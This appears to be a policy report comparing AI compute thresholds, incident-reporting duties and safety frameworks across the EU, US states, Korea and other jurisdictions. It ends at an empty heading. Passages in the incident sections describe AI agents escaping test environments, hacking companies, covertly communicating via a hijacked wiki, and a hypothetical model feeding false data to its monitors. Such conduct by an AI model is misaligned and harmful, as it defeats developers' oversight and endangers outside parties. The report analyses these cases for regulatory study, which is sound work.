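Korea also uses revenue, but to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local agent. A company with no address in the country must appoint one if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day during the last three months of that year. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, called these thresholds arbitrary and urged Korea to drop them, so that only high-impact systems would trigger closer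 oversight, whatever the company's size or nationality.

| Rule | Compute line | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
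| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Cutting-edge technology, and a broad and serious effect on basic rights | In force |

### A worked example

Analysts often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers divide the training text into word fragments called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of about six.

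For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the others. The provider must therefore notify the Commission under EU law, but the model doesn't count as a frontier model under California law. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

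Now suppose a second company, with revenue of $300 million, trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. The EU's presumption applies regardless of revenue. In California the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has only the lighter set of duties. New York's revenue condition excludes it. In Korea the model meets one of three conditions. If the company has no office there, it probably needs a local agent, because the threshold for that requirement is 10 billion won of AI revenue, or only about $7 million.

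Applying the formula to a model's advertised size can overstate its training compute. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, less than half of the EU's figure. Developers must separately add any compute used after the main training run, such as for reinforcement learning, because the formula leaves it out.

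### Where 10^26 came from

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report. Until it did so, the order applied an interim threshold, covering any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That was above every 2023 model in the data used by Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the largest of which was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. EU negotiators, who agreed their text that December, set their threshold low enough to include the leading models.

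SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the compute number and the full phrase from Biden's 2023 executive order, including "integer or floating-point". The shared wording is strong evidence that SB 53 borrowed from the order, which came first. The Biden administration had also reused the number in January 2025 in an export-control rule called the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration abandoned that May.

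Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said that it had set its compute threshold at 10^26 in view of advances in AI and overseas trends, and gave the US standard as an example. The explanation appears in *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release of 12 November 2025 that circulates in English translation. A note in the attachment lists both the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act and the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

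It is less clear which American text the ministry started from. By November 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order, and California's law was not yet in force. The ministry had presented its draft to a government committee on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and the Asia Business Daily was already reporting the 10^26 figure that month. The ministry therefore most likely started from the 2023 order or the Californian bill and added the enacted law later as support.

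The ministry may also have preferred the American threshold of 10^26, ten times the EU's, because it would affect fewer companies. The release describes a policy of promoting the industry and regulating only as far as necessary. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the threshold as one of several ways of narrowing the law, which is compatible with the ministry's own account.

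### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two had exceeded 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. Developers have released many large models since then, so both counts are almost certainly much higher as of December 2026.

In September 2025, the Korean government said that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met its 10^26 standard, although it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. Epoch AI's count was higher, even though compute is supposed to be easy to measure. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers most of its figures from hardware, training time and other clues. The ministry may have counted only models whose developers had confirmed the number.

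Kumar and Manning also forecast the counts for the end of 2028. They projected that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts are 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). If the medians are right, the American and Korean threshold of 10^26 will then cover more than twice as many models as the EU's threshold did in April 2025.

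The number of models each law covers could be quite different from these counts. A model sold only in China isn't subject to the EU's rules, and a company that heavily modifies a covered model may create another. The forecast also relies on a database of notable models, so its totals are probably too low, especially for models well behind the leaders.

### The case for a compute trigger

Ansari's paper on hardware lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. The second matters mainly for export controls. For a legal threshold, the main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A compute threshold also spares most companies from any assessment, because few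 can afford a training run that large.

Outsiders can detect large training runs, but regulators have so far made little use of this. The EU's rules and Biden's order both relied on companies to report their own figures, and as Ansari points out, neither included an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, which would allow a rough check. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centres, or a run divided between several providers. Chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their operations still need years of research.

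A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning note that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. This is a bigger problem for the EU than for California, because the EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones. As the most advanced models move further past 10^25, providers of models just above the threshold can argue more convincingly that their models no longer belong in that group, and the Commission could face many such arguments at once.

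One remedy is a threshold that moves. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Regulators could plan their staffing around that number. But to tell whether the law applied to it, a developer would need to know its competitors' compute, which is usually secret. A moving threshold would also exempt older models as newer ones overtook them. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after larger models appear. The choice therefore depends on whether the law is meant to monitor the leading developers or to control a fixed level of danger.

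### Reasoning-time compute and distillation

A more basic objection is that training compute predicts a model's capabilities less well than it once did. Many recent models improve their answers by using more compute when they are run, for instance to reason at length or to generate many attempts and choose the best. This compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute for each answer. The second model would fall below every threshold in force. These figures are illustrative, and the real trade-off varies greatly from task to task.

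Defenders of compute thresholds can partly answer this objection by pointing out that large models also improve when they reason for longer, so a training threshold still picks out most of the models with the highest potential. It is worse at catching smaller models that reach a level of ability that was dangerous when only the largest models had it. Both the European and Californian rules count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason as training, and leave out only the compute used when people run the model afterwards.

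Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and gain much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But producing the answers usually takes far less compute than training the larger model did, so the total may still be well under the 10^25 threshold. New York's original clause on distilled models dealt with the problem more directly, while California's definition has no equivalent.

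Critics of compute thresholds disagree about what regulators should do. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose work Ansari summarises, considers the thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Others, including Pistillo and colleagues, would keep them but add tests of what models can do and monitoring after release. Ansari takes a similar view, treating compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. ITIF thinks Korea's compute threshold creates paperwork without making companies more accountable, and would rather have regulators set performance standards for AI systems.

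Using a compute threshold as a filter for closer review works only if an authority can act on what the review finds. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations based on its capabilities, while California has no such power. Of the rules in force, the EU's is therefore the best protected against models that become highly capable through reasoning-time compute or distillation while staying below the threshold, provided that officials notice them in time.

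Korea's position is harder to classify. Schwab and colleagues record a power of designation there, but the clearest example in the act is a procedure for the ministry to confirm that a system is high-impact, based on how people use it. On 3 August 2026 Kim Sung-won and nine other legislators introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. It was one of nine bills to amend the act in about six weeks, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, and all nine were still pending that month.

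## Reporting serious incidents

An incident-reporting duty requires a company or public body to tell an authority when AI has caused serious harm or, under a few rules, might have caused it. Incident reports cover what happens once a model is in use, including failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas compute thresholds identify models that deserve attention before anyone uses them.

Every law that requires reporting has to specify who reports, to whom, which event triggers the report, by when, and what happens if nobody reports. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of the last four is missing. Europe's data-protection law includes all four, since a company that leaks personal data must notify a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine. Their test is slightly too strict, because even if a law only requires reporting "without undue delay",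 a court could find that a company that waited a year had broken it. But a regulator has a much easier case when the law gives a number of days.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Fines |
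| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No penalty of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
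| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
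| Brazil, court resolution | Courts, to the National Council of Justice | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Order to put things right |
| India, cyber-incident rule | Companies and public bodies, to the agency CERT-In | Cyber incident, including some that involve AI | 6 hours | Penalties under the general law on information technology |
| Korea, financial guidance | Financial companies, to their supervisor | AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, or concern that one may occur | "Immediately" | Nothing; the guidance is voluntary |
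| China, cyber-incident measures | Network operators, to internet regulators or the police | Cyber incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Penalties under cybersecurity law |

India and China have the shortest deadlines because both took them from cybersecurity, where a delay of a few hours can let an attack spread. CERT-In, which coordinates India's response to cyberattacks, already required reports within six hours, and newer guidelines list AI-assisted attacks among the incidents to report. China's cybersecurity measures, in force since November 2025, apply to network operators in general. Its separate generative AI measures require providers that find illegal content on their services to deal with it and report it to the authorities, but set no fixed deadline.

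A report written within six hours can contain little beyond the fact that something happened. The Code of Practice therefore calls for reports in stages. The provider sends a short first report by the deadline, an update at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Illinois modelled much of its act on the California and New York laws, so its reporting rules are likely to resemble theirs.

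### What counts as an incident

In 2024 the OECD defined a serious AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- a death, or serious harm to people's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
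- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The EU AI Act has almost the same list. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's full definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Nearly every item requires harm to have already occurred. The item on rights is a partial exception, because a company can break one of these laws before anyone can point to an injury.

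California's term, "critical safety incident", covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring.

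This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The first three events all require harm. The fourth doesn't, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Requiring reports only after harm occurs makes the duty predictable and limits the number of reports, but it works badly for some of the gravest events. If thieves copy a model that can help design a biological weapon, the developer may discover the theft the same day, but any deaths would happen somewhere else, perhaps a year later, and investigators might never trace them to the model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry": the company can see the dangerous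 event but not the harm, while the people who see the harm don't know about the event. They argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible damage is likely, and when no single party can see both the cause and the result. International health rules already work this way, requiring governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

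The thresholds in both lists also have problems. An engineer can't easily tell from a server log whether a model has infringed a fundamental right. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but they exclude medium-sized serious events, such as a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's rules on financial firms' computer systems, which use several measurable tests, such as whether a failure affected more than 10% of customers or lasted longer than 24 hours.

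### New York's borrowed definition

The RAISE Act originally defined a safety incident in terms of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covered several events that had not yet caused such harm, including theft of model weights, if they provided demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version replaced this definition with California's.

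Under New York's original wording, a developer might have had to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt. Under California's wording, which New York adopted, it doesn't. New York kept a much shorter deadline, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days. In the terms used for comparing provisions, the two laws have the same subject and trigger, but only part of the same design. From January 2027, any developer that both laws cover will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, since it would gain little by reporting to California twelve days later.

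### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 has the most detailed timetable of any binding AI-specific rule in the comparison, but it probably applies to almost nothing at present. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. On a literal reading, these include Article 73, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties. Schwab and colleagues count it as binding and in force.

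Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until that chapter takes effect. The first routine reports are therefore unlikely before December 2027.

Under the Omnibus, providers whose high-risk systems come under the AI Office's exclusive supervision will also report serious incidents directly to the Office rather than to national authorities, on the same timetable.

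The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, when it still expected the duty to start in August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, banks and insurers, which already report major computer failures under financial law, would have to file an AI Act report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, whose providers report under Article 55. That duty has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it.

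### Three invented events

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a hospital's triage system, built on a very large language model, wrongly sends a patient home, and she dies. In the second, thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, but nobody has yet used them to do harm. In the third, a developer discovers during ordinary internal use that its model has been sending false information to the monitoring software to avoid restrictions.

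Suppose that each event takes place where the rule applies, and that the developer is neither a court nor a financial company.

| Rule | Patient's death | Stolen weights | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 10 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU, Article 55 | Without undue delay, if the model contributed to the death | Probably not reportable until harm follows | Not reportable |
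| EU Code of Practice | 10 days, on the same condition | 5 days | Not reportable as an incident |
| California | Not reportable | Not reportable | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from 2027 | Not reportable | Not reportable | 72 hours, on the same condition about catastrophic risk |
| Brazil | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
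| India | Not reportable | 6 hours | Not reportable |
| Korea | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| China, cyber-incident measures | Not reportable | 4 hours, if rated "relatively major" or worse | Not reportable |

None of the three events is reportable everywhere, and only the EU would require a report of the death. The theft is reportable mainly under cybersecurity rules, because those depend on whether someone broke into a computer system, not on whether anyone was hurt. The Code of Practice goes further than the Act by treating a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident in itself. A company that hasn't signed the Code could reasonably argue that Article 55 alone doesn't require a report. Only the two American states would require a report of the deceptive model.

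Small changes in the facts would change several answers. If the patient had died because a frontier model escaped its developer's control, the American laws would apply. If the developer had found the deception in a test built to provoke it, no law in the table would require a report, even if the result was alarming. If a Brazilian court's chatbot had invented a precedent that influenced a judgment, the court might have to report it within 72 hours, although every other authority would ignore the event.

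### Few duties are complete

Schwab and colleagues made 105 records on incident reporting across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Of these, 27 are operative provisions, which require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 are confirmed absences. Australia has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and the UK has 44, but each has only two on reporting. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions on general-purpose AI and none on reporting. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting provisions, and France and Germany have only those from EU law.

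Most of the 27 provisions also lack a reporting deadline, a consequence for failing to report, or both. Six set a deadline, and 19 state no consequence. Only three have both: Article 73, the Omnibus provision that redirects some Article 73 reports to the AI Office, and the Brazilian court resolution. The first two share a timetable, so the sample contains only two distinct designs with both elements, and the Brazilian one binds only courts.

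Since January 2026, California has had a reporting duty that specifies an authority to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty. Until there are systems that Article 73 applies to, this is probably the only complete AI-specific reporting duty that binds the companies that build the models.

No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU has a binding reporting duty in force for providers of general-purpose models. Korea's AI Basic Act comes close. It requires operators of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but not to report incidents to the government. A draft ministry rule (a "notification") under the act, for operators above the compute threshold, was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may fill part of this gap.

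Eight of the 27 provisions route AI incident reports through existing channels for other problems, such as cyberattacks, financial crime or privacy breaches. This is quick, but the original conditions for reporting often still apply. If an AI system gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice without leaking data or interrupting a service, a company may have no duty to report it under rules written for leaks and outages.

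Israel avoided this problem by changing what triggers a report. Its anti-money-laundering authority told banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes raised suspicion, so officials can pick out the AI cases. India made a smaller change of the same kind when it named AI-assisted attacks in its cyber-incident guidelines.

### Near misses and slow harms

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because they reveal the same faults as crashes and happen more often. The same is probably true of AI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs.

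No binding rule in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires companies to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice mentions them but leaves the provider to judge whether one has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. If so, the provider updates its safety documents, which is how the AI Office learns of the near miss. Korea's voluntary financial guidance is more demanding, because concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report.

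The main objection to a general reporting duty is that it would probably produce too many reports. Automated monitoring of AI systems already produces more alerts than human reviewers can easily check. If developers had to forward every suspicious one, regulators could miss the few that mattered. Sidhu and colleagues also list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. California's clause on deception avoids most of this difficulty by naming one kind of event and requiring evidence of increased risk. Legislators could treat the theft of a frontier model's weights in the same way.

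Harm that builds up slowly is harder to handle, because every rule in the comparison is written for a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues examined this problem in ten real cases, using eight criteria they had designed for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert and three required no action.

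In two of the five cases, each individual harm was fairly small. In the first, xAI's Grok produced up to about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but that the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. The second case drew on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers' criteria covered both cases only because one criterion groups incidents with a common cause. Neither the EU's definition nor California's has an equivalent.

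The test is only modest evidence that grouping works, because the researchers chose the cases, designed the criteria and judged the results themselves. It is better evidence of what current definitions leave out. For continuous harm, the researchers suggest a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and issue an alert when losses rise above a set level. An AI developer would report an unusual rise in, say, conversations about self-harm. Nobody can set such a level yet, because companies measure these problems in different ways and publish figures only occasionally.

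### Putting reports together

If the same fault appears in models from three companies, each may report its own case or decide that it is too small to report. None of the provisions in Schwab and colleagues' sample gives an authority the job of comparing reports across companies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even within the EU, reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California does slightly better, because from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. However, the law covers few developers, and few events qualify.

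Simply adding up reports would also be misleading. A rising total can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that companies have become more willing to report. What counts as one incident matters just as much. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Because one entry can describe many conversations, they estimated that those 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Authorities in different countries would need a common rule for counting incidents before their totals could be compared.

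### Whether to punish silence

India is the only jurisdiction in the sample that deliberately left out penalties. Its AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database to which companies could report without fear of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. The reasoning comes from industries such as aviation, where people admit mistakes more readily if they won't lose their licence for it.

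The argument is weaker for companies that build AI models. Pilots have a strong reason to report faults because a hidden fault may kill them, whereas a developer may avoid a lawsuit and bad publicity by hiding one. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue for mandatory reports because developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. The two positions can be reconciled, since a law can fine a company for staying silent and also prevent an honest report from being used against it. None of the main rules compared here clearly does both.

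Penalties also can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The Commission has tried to widen its sources by opening confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

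### The first European cases

The EU's rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both developers had told the Commission privately before going public. The Commission's power to impose fines began only that August.

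Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring, posted about 18,000 messages there over two months and used it to communicate with one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had found out, and also filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

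It isn't clear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the Act's definition nor the Code's deadlines obviously apply. California's clause on deception might fit better, but only if the agents were evading OpenAI's monitoring and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If those fail, it can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. By late August, within weeks of the Office gaining these powers, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak's *AI companies get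 information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that the Commission then sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission already had did not give a full count.

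The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act doesn't cover these events. The Act exempts research, and Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The opposing argument is that the breaches show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, which people familiar with the Commission's thinking described as a possible basis for a case.

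In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. If they do, the Commission will have to decide whether developers must report what a model does before its release. The Hugging Face breach and the attacks by Claude both happened during testing, so if the Commission decides that developers don't have to, the EU would rely on companies to volunteer reports of similar events.

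## Published safety frameworks and model reports

In a safety framework, an AI developer explains how it will look for severe risks in its models, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, which the industry usually calls a system card or model card, describes one model and what the developer found when assessing it. Leading developers wrote both voluntarily before any law required them. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish both, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send much more detailed versions to a regulator.

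### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed possible safety policies, and the government encouraged developers to publish their own before the summit it hosted that November. OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

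Most of these frameworks use "if-then" rules. The developer picks a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model against it. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for instance, the developer might have to guard the model's weights more strictly and add safeguards that block certain requests before releasing it.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the Korean and British governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

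The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and not every signatory kept them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers with the EU Code. It listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

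### California, New York and the EU Code compared

| Element | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Large frontier developers; every frontier developer for a basic model report | Same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Risks | Catastrophic risk | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and others the provider identifies |
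| For the public | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| For the authority only | A summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership | The complete framework and model report |
| Updates | Yearly review of the framework; material changes public within 30 days, with reasons | Same | Framework assessment at least yearly; new report on the most capable models normally every six months |
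| Redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | Same | None in the regulator's copy, except where national security law requires them in a model report |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | Non-retaliation is one listed sign of a healthy "risk culture" |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | None of its own, but fines under the AI Act |

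**Risks.** Both state laws cover only catastrophic risks, with the same threshold for casualties or damage as California's incident-reporting rules. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also requires the harm to arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

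These overlap with three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must examine. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model that misled millions of voters without injuring anyone or damaging property would be a concern under the Code but not under either state law.

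California lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address, including thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The developer can largely choose how to address each one. The Code is more prescriptive. Its risk tiers must be measurable, at least one must be beyond what the model can already do, and the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

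The Code also commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy. A developer that found a grave risk could still release the model without breaching this part of the act, as long as its own framework allowed it.

California requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, by the day of release. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

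The EU's AI Office gets much more information. A signatory's report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and give all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. EU officials can therefore check evidence that Californian officials would normally see only in summary. The European public has a weaker guarantee, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk.

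California has one useful confidential channel, through which large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A report tied to public release would miss models like the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

**Redactions.** Under California's SB 53, developers decide what to remove from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no procedure for officials to request that version, although the attorney general could seek it in an investigation.

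California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

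New York's original act protected a wider group, including contractors, but the amended act has no such protections, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The EU has a general whistleblower directive, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter saw gaps in it. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for AI cases.

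A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million per violation in California. Under both state laws, a smaller frontier developer, such as one with revenue of $300 million, must publish the basic report, but the penalties for failing to publish apply only to large frontier developers.

### Korea and China

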